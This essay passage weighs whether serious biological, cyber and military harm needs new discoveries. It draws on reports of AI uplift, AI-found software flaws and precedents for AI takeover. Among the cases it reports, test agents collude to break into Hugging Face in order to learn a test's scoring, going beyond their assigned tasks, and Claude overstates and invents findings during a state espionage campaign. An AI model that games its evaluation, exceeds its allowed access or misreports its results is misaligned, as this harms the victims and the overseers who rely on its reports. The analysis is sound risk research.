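Short prompts may also fail to show what a model can do for someone who knows where to look. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, studied this in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025). A group of scientists had identified a new kind of biological threat, and shortly before they published a warning about it, Esvelt asked 12 biologists with graduate training to predict what would happen if someone released the organism. The ten who used Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 28 on his marking scheme, and the two who had only web search scored 43.

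The result changed when one of the scientists behind the warning questioned the models. With this guidance Sonnet scored 80, while a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored only 5. Esvelt takes this as evidence that models pass through four stages:

1. The model cannot reason about the threat, even with help from someone who knows of it.
2. It can do so, but only with that help.
3. It can reveal the threat to an expert who does not know of it.
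4. It can reveal the threat to an unskilled user.

He put Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second. The study covers one threat and has only two people in its comparison group, so it cannot measure uplift. But the stages help interpret the later exercise with GPT-6.2 Astra. The two experts were imitating an attacker without specialist knowledge, so the weakness they found is evidence that the model has not reached the fourth stage. It may still have reached the third, where a trained biologist might learn of a danger that no colleague has mentioned.

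### Five researchers and their altered agents

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes each of the five biological cases in Anthropic's September report on misuse. In all five, scientists started with something known and wanted to change it.

| What the scientists used Claude for | Known starting point | What would be new |
|---|---|---|
| A grant application to make a virus spread more easily or do more harm | A virus that already causes outbreaks | The altered virus |
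| Weeks of work on adapting an animal virus to people | A virus of birds | A strain that spreads better between people |
| A funding application to help viruses evade immune defences | A well-known family of viruses | The altered viruses |
| A catalogue of animal venom toxins and a system for optimising them, presented as drug research | Natural toxins | The optimised versions |
| Redesigning lethal toxins, with a request to keep their identity vague | Toxins from bacteria and viruses | The redesigned toxins |

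All five therefore concerned new capability rather than simply copying a known weapon, though the venom catalogue also gathered known toxins. This doesn't show that attackers prefer new agents, because scientists with innocent aims would produce the same pattern. Researchers are expected to produce something new, and few funders would pay for an exact copy of a familiar virus.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the work was connected to a state weapons programme. He noted that the pathogens are current threats to public health, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Bettelheim and Owens report that the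 company did not take the five cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

Two of the five cases involved funding applications, so the scientists presumably already had the central idea and wanted help writing it up. In one of those cases, Claude refused and the group sent its request to a different model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. A rule that restricted only models capable of original biology would not have covered this kind of help.

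### Whether the worst catastrophe would need a new agent

The case that dangerous capability requires discovery starts with a hypothesis, which Sandbrink relies on, that natural pathogens may face an evolutionary trade-off between spreading easily and doing severe harm. Suppose each patient infects one other person a day. A virus that leaves its hosts active for ten days reaches ten people, while one that kills in two days reaches only two. The deadlier virus would have to be five times as infectious per day to keep up, so evolution tends to favour the milder one. A designer could aim for both easy spread and severe harm, so Sandbrink thinks design tools might lead to pathogens much worse than anything in nature, including some that threaten humanity's existence.

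The trade-off is weaker than this example suggests. It hardly affects a virus such as HIV, which kills long after it has spread and has killed more than 40 million people. A designed virus would also keep evolving after release. If its deadliness slowed its spread, milder variants would tend to replace it, though perhaps only after many deaths.

People who think dangerous capability doesn't require novel discovery can point to the influenza pandemic of 1918, which killed perhaps 50 million people out of 1.8 billion. The same share of today's population would be about 230 million, probably more than any pandemic has killed. Defences have improved since 1918, because doctors now have vaccines, intensive care and antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows influenza. Without those improvements, nobody would have to invent anything to cause a disaster on that scale. A known agent is therefore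 most dangerous where defenders have not prepared for it or have let their preparations lapse.

There is much less historical evidence that known agents could end humanity. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, and the population eventually recovered. A disease that left no survivors would be unlike any on record, so it would very probably be new. The claim that catastrophe requires novel discovery is therefore quite plausible for extinction by disease. It is much weaker for a pandemic that kills tens of millions, and false for a chemical attack that kills a dozen people on a subway.

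*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* treats biological misuse as relatively low-stakes for models that a company can withdraw, because people will probably notice small-scale misuse before anything large happens. This makes sense for chemicals and for diseases that do not spread from person to person. But a contagious agent, whether known or new, might cause large-scale harm in the first successful attack, with no smaller misuse beforehand to serve as a warning.

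Even if extinction would require a discovery, the AI need not be the one to make it. People identified the threat in Esvelt's study without AI, and they published a warning to persuade other scientists not to create the organism. A model can now learn about the danger by reading the public literature. Building the organism would still require years of difficult laboratory work, but AI could speed up much of that work without producing any original ideas about weapons.

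## Cyberattacks with known methods and with new ones

Hackers can test new methods far more easily than people who design pathogens can, but many cyberattacks need no new method at all.

### Three levels of novelty

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider do something the program's owner did not intend. Suppose a program reserves memory for a name of 100 letters but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites other data in memory, which may crash the program or change what it does. Programmers have known about this kind of memory error since the 1970s.

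Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that an attacker must find a flaw in software and also build an exploit that makes use of it. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maker doesn't yet know about it. Once the maker learns of the flaw, it can publish a patch, a correction that users install.

An attack can be new to different degrees:

1. **Running existing tools.** The attacker uses public programs, stolen passwords, or flaws whose patches the victim has not installed.
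2. **Finding a new flaw of a known kind.** Nobody had noticed this particular memory error, but programmers have seen thousands like it.
3. **Inventing a new kind of attack.** In 2018 researchers published Spectre, which steals secrets by exploiting the way processors save time by guessing what they will have to do next. It affected most modern processors, even when the programs running on them contained no errors.

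Defenders can stop many existing attack tools by installing patches. No patch exists for a zero-day, but general precautions against memory errors may limit the damage. Defenders may have no protection against a new kind of attack.

### An espionage campaign with ordinary tools

The best-documented case of AI running existing tools is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

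The company estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and getting in, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. If people do 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same staff can run five to ten times as many operations, provided the AI does its share as well as they would have.

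Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. It claimed to have login details that did not work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considers a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group's own code connected those programs to Claude, work that Anthropic describes as "integration rather than novel capabilities". Claude also found weaknesses in the targets' own systems and wrote code to exploit them, so the campaign went a little beyond existing tools. But the one weakness Anthropic names is of a well-known type. Anthropic did not identify the victims, so outsiders cannot judge how much the group stole.

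### Old flaws that nobody had found

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better at finding new flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to.

The researchers searched for vulnerabilities by giving copies of the model a program's source code and asking each to find one. Each copy started from a different file, beginning with the files most likely to contain flaws, and a final copy checked the reports. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash other people's machines over the internet. The run that found this flaw cost under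 $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

Mythos Preview was also much better at building exploits than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in a repeat of the experiment.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May, Anthropic and about 50 partner organisations had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious flaws. Anthropic's separate scan of over 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 that the model had rated as serious. About 91 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were both real and serious.

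Later and more widely available models have added to the total. Companies patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy access to. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly update for July and credited AI for the surge.

Most of these flaws seem to belong to long-known classes. In *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category*, Verma (2026) sorted 186 published flaws credited to AI. Between 50 and 58 per cent were memory errors, depending on which of Verma's two counts is used, compared with under a fifth of all flaws published in 2026. Only about 4 per cent were injection flaws, where an attacker disguises a command as ordinary input, compared with at least a fifth of all flaws published that year. Verma, who works for a security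 company, concludes that AI is changing which flaws people find as well as how fast they find them.

The difference may partly reflect what people had the models look for. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors because the most critical software is prone to them, a standard tool can confirm them immediately, and their team knew them well. Either way, both classes of bug are decades old.

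Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reached a similar view. Its *The zero-days are numbered* describes 271 flaws that Mythos Preview helped to find in the browser, all of which an elite human researcher could have found. Mozilla doubts that future models will uncover entirely new forms of vulnerability, because people design Firefox in separate parts so that they can reason about it. That argument is good for one well-organised program, but weaker for systems that grew without a plan and for hardware, where Spectre originated.

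### Whether a new flaw of a known kind is a discovery

Nobody had reported the OpenBSD flaw before a language model found it, so the training data cannot have included a description of it. Carlini and colleagues chose to test for zero-days for this reason. The flaw is a counterexample to a reader's claim, in a comment under Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), that language models can find only known instances of known classes, which they have picked up from their training data. A commenter on another Schneier on Security post, *LLMs are Getting a Lot Better and Faster*, draws a more useful distinction between an unknown instance of a known class and an unknown class.

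An unknown instance of a known type of flaw is a discovery in the same sense as a new species of beetle, which adds to the catalogue without changing anyone's idea of what a beetle is. Wolf, who wants an AI that doubts the textbooks, is presumably looking for more than this. Someone may also have known about the flaw already, since spies and criminals have good reasons to keep such finds secret.

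Even when a flaw belongs to a known class, the flaw itself is new to the defender, which matters more for danger. Knowing the class does help the defender somewhat. Browsers, for example, run risky code in a walled-off process, so an attacker who exploits one memory error may still be stuck inside it. But in one test, Mythos Preview combined four flaws to get through a browser's layers of protection. Combining several new flaws of known kinds can sometimes achieve as much as a new kind of attack.

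### The attack on HAWK

The flaws in browsers and operating systems were programmers' mistakes. Mythos Preview also found a weakness in the mathematics of HAWK, a digital signature scheme used to prove that a message or program comes from its supposed sender. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) says an international team developed HAWK to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. The scheme had reached the third round of a competition for new American standards, after two years of expert review.

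Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude found a much faster attack on the cryptographic scheme HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK is based on a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. A symmetry of a lattice, or automorphism, is a transformation that leaves the grid looking the same, as when a sheet of graph paper is turned by 90 degrees. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a symmetry beyond the trivial ones could use it to attack the scheme. They had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that could be found efficiently, and Claude found one.

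Several copies of the model worked together, reading the literature and running calculations. One copy dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to make it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mainly advised on organisation, such as how to keep track of ideas.

The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of strength doubles an attacker's work, so halving the strength cuts the work by far more than half. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. An attack that now takes an hour would previously have taken about 7,700 years.

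Larger versions of HAWK remain impractical to attack. The designers could have doubled the key size to restore its original strength, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. They withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to PostQuantum.com's September 2026 article *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. No system in use depended on HAWK, so nobody's data was at risk.

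Claude's attack on HAWK falls somewhat short of being a new kind of attack. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's post on the blog Cryptography Engineering, it contains no fundamentally new mathematics and extends tools that were "lying around and well-known". It also works only against HAWK, not other lattice schemes. Claude applied known tools more thoroughly than the reviewers had, which was enough to eliminate a candidate standard.

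Anthropic's other result is a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. Standard AES scrambles each message in ten rounds, and researchers often study weaker versions to see how much safety margin there is. Mythos Preview devised a technique it called the Möbius Bridge, which makes the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. Like the faster algorithm for 3SUM, this result has had no practical effect so far.

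At first Claude declined to try, saying that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for genuinely new ideas. The improved attack still requires the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

The HAWK attack was also easier to check than the AES attack. Anyone can run it on a weakened version of HAWK and see that it recovers the key, while two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct.

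### Seven hundred agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had launched the agents to test its models' hacking skills and meant each one to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an improvised message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

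OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes agents using both login details that Hugging Face's users had accidentally exposed on the internet and previously unknown flaws. At one point the agents made what OpenAI calls "creative use of combinations of publicly available tools". They ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private collections of code. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling a single worker to having administrator access to several groups of machines.

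The break-in required finding new flaws, but they were of familiar kinds, so the agents didn't need a new kind of attack. It is less clear how much the break-in depended on the number of agents. As an invented example, if each agent has a 0.5 per cent chance of finding a way in, a single agent will almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one of 700 succeeds is 97 per cent (1 − 0.995⁷⁰⁰). If the agents share what they find, one success is enough for all of them. Copies of the same model tend to try the same things, so the real advantage of using many agents is smaller than in this example.

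Sharing findings did matter at Hugging Face. One agent found working login details and posted them. The next day it found a way to make the company's servers reveal private data. Another agent reproduced this and posted the result, and hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, partly because some agents gave up their own tasks to gather information for the rest.

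However, those milestones came from the group's other projects, and METR finds it hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the compromise to a single instance of an unreleased research model, so most of the 700 may have contributed little to the damage. On this evidence, new flaws and exposed passwords made the break-in possible, and the large number of agents made it more likely that one would find them and let others exploit them quickly.

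### What serious harm has required

Past attacks by people show how rarely serious harm has depended on a new kind of attack:

| Harm | Case | What was new to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel shortages in the eastern United States | Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Nothing essential; the attackers had a stolen password |
| Disabled computers in hospitals and companies | WannaCry, 2017 | Little; it used a leaked exploit, and a patch had been out for two months |
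| A power cut affecting about 225,000 customers | Ukraine, 2015 | Little; the attackers stole passwords and used the operators' own controls |
| About 1,000 wrecked centrifuges in Iran | Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Several new flaws of known kinds |
| Espionage through forged Windows updates | Flame, found in 2012 | A new variant of a known attack on digital signatures |

Existing tools have been enough for espionage, extortion and a power cut. Stuxnet used previously unknown flaws to reach its target, but its makers also needed detailed knowledge of the centrifuges. Flame comes closest to a new kind of attack. Its makers improved a known mathematical method, as in the HAWK case, but unlike the attack on HAWK, theirs worked on signatures that real computers trusted.

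Sceptics can reply that none of these cases was a catastrophe. NotPetya, perhaps the most expensive cyberattack in history, did about $10 billion of damage in 2017 and apparently killed no one. Companies can restore data from backups and replace computers. Lasting physical damage is harder to cause, because the attacker must understand the particular plant and usually cannot test the attack on a private copy of it. The Hugging Face intrusion also did little damage. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders accessed a limited set of internal data and several credentials, with no sign that they had tampered with public models.

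Finding more flaws with AI has not led to a matching rise in attacks. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck for the first half of 2026, in which attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI. That is 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for other flaws. The Next Web reports that 126 of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger had reached the official catalogue and that attackers were known to have used one.

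Verma found a higher rate for AI-discovered flaws (2.2 per cent) than for all flaws (0.5 per cent), but this finding rests on only four cases. Both counts may also have been made too early, because evidence of an attack often surfaces late and the strongest models were available for only part of the period.

Tests of Mythos Preview also give the sceptics some support. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*, which covers the same evaluation, reports that the model could not reliably attack well-protected networks on its own. These results date from April, three months before the break-in at Hugging Face.

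The modest losses at Hugging Face are weaker evidence than they look, because the agents were after information about a test. Intruders with the same access who wanted to destroy data could have done far more damage with the same techniques. Recovery also depends on having enough specialists to rebuild the systems, and each attack in the table left most of the world's specialists free to help. If AI let one group attack thousands of hospitals, banks and power companies in the same week, there might be too few of them, even if every attack used a method that had been public for years.

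## Conquests won with existing techniques

Even a very destructive cyberattack does not put the attacker in charge of a country, because a conqueror has to make people obey. Some conquerors have managed this with few soldiers. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, used three such conquerors to argue that a small force can sometimes take over a large region with only somewhat better technology. Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire in Mexico between 1519 and 1521. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in Peru in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque won Portugal a chain of ports around the Indian Ocean between 1507 and 1515.

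### The view that a conqueror must outweigh everyone else

Kokotajlo thinks conquest is mostly a matter of persuading people to obey. A conqueror has to look like a better leader than the rivals do, and can defeat them one at a time, with each victory bringing in allies for the next battle. He was answering a simple model of conquest, which he described in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that model, anyone who wants to rule the world must be stronger than the rest of it combined, so an AI that started in one laboratory with little money would need godlike intelligence or technology.

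He accepts that technology explains part of the conquistadors' success. To show that it was not the only cause, he imagines that Cortés gave his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them to use it and left. He doubts they would have conquered Mexico, even though they knew the country far better than Cortés did. He thinks they would have lacked skill in strategy and diplomacy, such as knowing which promises they could safely break.

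In his view, the invaders had that skill because they had practised. Spaniards had already conquered the Canary Islands, Pizarro could copy Cortés, and the Portuguese had spent most of a century seizing ports and building forts along the African coast. The Aztecs and Incas had no experience of invaders from overseas.

The invaders lacked many other advantages. Cortés knew little about Mexico when he landed with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. He had sailed without permission and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. Pizarro's side later fought a civil war over Peru.

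Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and that his explanation was a guess. By the time of the talk, he had read some histories of the conquests and had not changed his mind. But his critics can draw on plenty of work by historians.

### Who did the fighting

The table mostly follows the economist Philip Hoffman's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), which draws on historians' estimates of the forces involved.

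| Event | Invaders | Local help | Opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture of Malacca, 1511 | About 1,000 | A few hundred Indian soldiers; Chinese merchants lent boats | Nearly 20 times as many |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, 1521 | About 900 | About 75,000 warriors and porters | At least 80,000 warriors |
| Capture of the Inca emperor, 1532 | 167 | None | A bodyguard of 5,000 to 6,000, with a large army nearby |
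| Siege of Cuzco, 1536–37 | 190 | Some local allies | More than 100,000 |

Little more than 1% of the soldiers on Cortés's side at Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, came from Europe. Carballo (2021), in *Native conquistadors*, writes that the conquest would have been impossible without Indigenous allies. The most important were the Tlaxcaltecs, whose city-state had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought Cortés in September 1519, then joined him with tens of thousands of experienced warriors and sheltered his army after the Aztecs drove it out of Tenochtitlan.

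The historian Matthew Restall has done much to replace the old story of 500 heroic Spaniards. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, reports that Restall now regrets the phrase "native allies", because local leaders often made the alliances and the Spaniards joined them. Stefan Rinke, whom Dyck also reviews, treats the fall of Tenochtitlan as the climax of a larger war among the peoples of the region.

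Because the winning side had a large army, the Mexican case shows that a group can end up in control without supplying most of the soldiers, not that a tiny force can beat a huge one. Kokotajlo can accept this objection, since he describes conquest as collecting allies. But anyone hoping to repeat Cortés's success would need to find a strong local ally like Tlaxcala.

The Tlaxcaltecs also misjudged what they were joining. According to Carballo, powerful cities in the region took tribute from the places they defeated but let them run their own politics and religion. Spain wanted direct control. Tlaxcala still kept some autonomy for the rest of the century, and its soldiers helped Spain conquer land as far away as Central America. The Kaqchikel Maya of Guatemala, who also allied with the Spaniards, later rose against them twice.

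Hoffman thinks the alliances are evidence that Spanish technology was important. In his view, people joined Cortés because his weapons made him seem likely to win. The Tlaxcaltecs could not take Tenochtitlan alone, but Spanish horsemen and swordsmen could open gaps in the Aztec lines for their allies to follow through. Cortés also built 13 small warships for the lake around the city. These drove off Aztec canoes and helped starve the defenders.

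### Disease and the Indian Ocean

Many readers objected that Kokotajlo had left out smallpox, which they saw as the real cause of the conquest. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 with the expedition that came to arrest Cortés, who was already holding the emperor Moctezuma hostage. Later that year it struck Tenochtitlan and killed Moctezuma's successor. It also killed many of Cortés's allies, though Hoffman notes that Cortés could replace their dead leaders with people loyal to him. Enough Aztec warriors survived to defend the city for three months.

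In Peru, an epidemic killed the ruling emperor and helped set off a civil war between his sons, which ended just as Pizarro arrived. Hoffman reports doubts that this epidemic was smallpox, which had probably not yet reached the Incas.

Kokotajlo replied that disease helped mainly by causing disorder that the Spaniards could exploit. Simple arithmetic partly supports him. If the Aztecs ruled five million people, they outnumbered the 500 Spaniards who landed by 10,000 to one, and an epidemic that killed half of them would still have left a ratio of 5,000 to one. But an epidemic also kills commanders and officials, leaves crops unharvested, and makes survivors doubt their rulers, so an empire that loses half its people may lose much more than half its strength.

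The Indian Ocean is a better test because people there had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans, so smallpox gave Albuquerque no advantage. Hoffman makes the same point about the later colonisation of India in an interview with Caltech.

Albuquerque conquered much less, however, taking ports rather than empires like those Cortés and Pizarro took. He failed to capture Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea and spices continued to reach Europe through Egypt, although Kokotajlo writes that he had completed his plan to control Indian Ocean trade by that year. StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, a review of a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman, says that before 1800 western Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease mattered more than military superiority. The claim is a little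 too strong, because the British already controlled Bengal by then, but disease probably explains a good deal of the difference between Albuquerque's conquests and those in the Americas.

### Old to the invaders, new to the defenders

A third group of critics thinks Kokotajlo understated the technological gap. The Aztecs fought with blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass that is very sharp but breaks easily. The Incas mostly used clubs, slings and copper-tipped axes, and neither people had seen a horse before the Spanish arrived.

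Guns made less difference in the Spanish conquests than one might expect. Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012) quotes Restall, who explains that the Spaniards had few guns, that damp air spoiled the powder, and that most gunmen were lucky to fire once before the enemy reached them. Restall considers the steel sword more valuable than a horse, a gun and a war dog together. A Spaniard with a sword could fight for hours and come away with light wounds.

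In the discussion after Kokotajlo's talk, a listener suggested that steel armour had made the Spaniards almost invulnerable. Kokotajlo answered that many of them exchanged it for the Aztecs' padded cloth, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. Many Spaniards also died in battle, and the Aztecs almost wiped out the expedition more than once.

The siege of Cuzco suggests that he still underestimates the gap. Fewer than 200 Spaniards, with some local allies, held out there for about a year against an army of more than 100,000, which they could hardly have done by cunning alone.

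Even an overwhelming technical advantage need not involve invention. The Spaniards' steel swords and horses were new to the defenders, but Europeans had used steel swords for well over a thousand years, and armies in Europe and Asia had used horses for even longer. So even if the Spaniards had a huge technical lead, their victories don't show that conquest requires discovery.

The Portuguese case is different because their opponents also had guns, sometimes more than they did. The Portuguese advantage was a large ocean-going sailing ship armed with cannon. *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution*, by Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus, describes this ship as the main naval innovation of the sixteenth century, and Portugal was among the first to build a permanent navy around it. So at sea, Albuquerque depended on something fairly new to the world.

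On land the Portuguese had no comparable advantage, and they took little territory. Resenha Crítica's *The First World Empire*, a review of a book on Portuguese warfare, reports that any military edge they had in western India was too small for large-scale conquest. They divided their opponents and recruited locally, and most soldiers who fought for Portugal overseas were not European. Sharman's *Myths of military revolution* similarly attributes European expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and, even more, to Europeans' deference to powerful Asian and African states.

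### Bengal, the Mongols and France

The British conquest of Bengal depended even less on new weapons. In June 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company, a British trading firm, fought the ruler of Bengal at Plassey. Clive had about 3,000 soldiers, most of them Indian, against an army of about 50,000 with far more cannon. But he had made a secret agreement with Mir Jafar, who commanded a large part of the opposing army and wanted the throne. Powerful Bengali bankers supported the plot. Mir Jafar's troops stood by while the rest of the army broke up, and Clive lost only about 20 men.

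The Company made Mir Jafar ruler and later replaced him when he no longer served its interests. In 1765, after another victory, it obtained the right to collect Bengal's taxes, which paid for more soldiers and further conquests. Its troops were better drilled than most of their opponents, but its bargain with Mir Jafar decided the battle of Plassey. The conquest of Bengal also partly answers the objection about disease, since the British built a land empire there among people who had the same immunity as they did.

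The Mongols began with even fewer advantages in equipment. Mounted archers had terrorised settled peoples for well over a thousand years before Genghis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206. He mixed men from different tribes in units of ten, a hundred and a thousand, so that they were loyal to their commanders rather than their clans. His armies could separate, travel long distances and meet again for battle. When he died, he had perhaps 130,000 soldiers and had taken much of northern China from the Jin dynasty, which had ruled some 50 million people.

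The Mongols were also very good at using other people's knowledge. Chinese engineers helped them attack walled cities in Persia. Engineers from the Middle East later built them powerful stone-throwing machines to attack Xiangyang, a fortress of the Song dynasty in southern China. Those machines had been in use around the Mediterranean for decades, but Xiangyang's defenders had not faced them before. The fortress surrendered in 1273, and the Song lost their last territory in 1279.

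The Mongol empire also shows a limit to Kokotajlo's idea that each conquest makes the next one easier. If that were always true, we would expect someone to have conquered the world by now. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk estimated that large premodern empires seldom grew much beyond 60 million people. The Mongol empire reached about 110 million and then split in a war of succession. Conquerors gain soldiers and taxes from new territory, but they also have to govern over longer distances, in more languages, and with more generals who might want to rule.

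When Germany defeated France in 1940, the two armies had similar technology. Germany attacked with about 2,400 tanks, most of them light. France had more than 3,000, and its best tanks had thicker armour and stronger guns, but Germany concentrated its tanks in a few divisions, gave most of them radios, and supported them closely with aircraft. It sent its main force through the Ardennes, a hilly forest where French commanders did not expect a large attack, and reached the sea in ten days. France signed an armistice after six weeks. Germany had not invented tanks, radios or aircraft, but few armies had used them together in this way.

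### A test of how armies use their weapons

One could pick battles like these to support almost any theory. *Military Power* (2004), by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle, tests the idea more systematically. It compares an army's equipment and numbers with what Biddle calls force employment, the doctrine and tactics by which the army uses them.

He argues that by 1914 guns had become so deadly that moving large groups of soldiers across open ground was suicidal. During the First World War, armies responded with methods he calls the modern system. Soldiers spread out, use cover and move in small groups while others fire to suppress the enemy. Infantry, artillery and later tanks work together. Defenders arrange their positions in depth and keep reserves, so they can still stop an attacker who breaks the first line.

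Biddle combines statistics on past wars with three detailed cases and a computer simulation. He finds that standard measures of a country's material strength do little better than a coin toss at predicting who wins. He chose two of his cases because they should be hard for his theory to explain:

- In March 1918 Germany attacked the British in northern France with hardly any tanks and only a small advantage in numbers along the front. Most accounts of the period's technology would predict stalemate, but the Germans used the new methods and broke through.
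- In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks and about 2,000 bombers. They advanced in exposed formations against a deep defence, gained about seven miles and lost several hundred tanks.

The third case is the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition destroyed Iraq's army with few losses of its own. That result required Iraqi mistakes as well as the advanced weapons that people often credit. Biddle replayed one of the tank battles in a Defense Department simulation. When the simulated Iraqis prepared their positions properly and posted guards, they inflicted far heavier losses on the same American tanks. American losses also rose when he removed some of the Americans' advanced equipment.

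*Military Power* mainly finds that better weapons do the most harm to forces that expose themselves, so as weapons improve, the gap widens between armies that have mastered the modern system and armies that haven't. This fits Mexico and Peru fairly well, where steel and horses were most effective against crowded warriors on open ground. But Biddle studied land battles between armies, and his theory explains little about bribing a general or kidnapping an emperor. Germany also still lost the war eight months after its 1918 attack.

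His account also suggests that existing techniques can be hard to use. Armies have known the principles of the modern system since 1918, yet many still cannot carry them out. The system requires long training and junior officers who make their own decisions, and rulers who fear a coup may not want officers to have that independence.

### Conquests that had to wait

Some conquests did depend on something new. The land walls of Constantinople kept out attackers for about a thousand years, until the Ottomans breached them with huge cannon in 1453. In tropical Africa, Europeans seldom got far from the coast because malaria and other fevers killed them so quickly. When Britain sent an expedition up the River Niger in 1841, at least a quarter of the Europeans died. In 1854 another expedition took regular doses of quinine, and nobody died of malaria. French chemists had first extracted quinine from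 the bark of a South American tree in 1820.

At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an army under British command used new weapons (machine guns, modern artillery and river gunboats) against about 50,000 men. It killed some 10,000 of them, while fewer than 50 of its own soldiers died. Portugal had been in Angola since the sixteenth century, but HistoryNet describes its control there as marginal even into the twentieth.

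Hoffman's figures give a rough idea of how much industrial technology contributed. Europeans had taken control of 35 per cent of the world's land by 1800, when industrialisation had barely begun in Britain and had not begun elsewhere. By 1914 the figure was 84 per cent, counting former colonies such as the United States. More than half of the total was therefore gained in the period when steamships, modern rifles and quinine became available, though other things changed in that period too. The earlier 35 per cent is only partial evidence that existing techniques were enough, because European guns, ships and fortresses had been improving for 300 years.

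### Japan's response and the expeditions that failed

Defenders can also adopt their attackers' techniques. Dyck notes that the Incas captured Spanish horses and forced prisoners to make gunpowder. Their revolt of 1536 destroyed several columns of Spanish reinforcements, but it came more than three years after Pizarro seized the emperor, when the Spaniards already held Cuzco and had many local supporters.

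Japan had more time and used it better. When Portuguese castaways brought firearms in the 1540s, Japanese smiths copied them, and within a few decades armies there relied on guns. In 1853 American warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. Japanese leaders knew that Britain had beaten China a decade earlier, so they understood the danger without having to lose a war themselves. They signed treaties they hated, and in 1868 a group of reformers overthrew the government. The new rulers hired foreign experts, introduced conscription and built a modern navy. Japan defeated China in 1895 and Russia in 1905.

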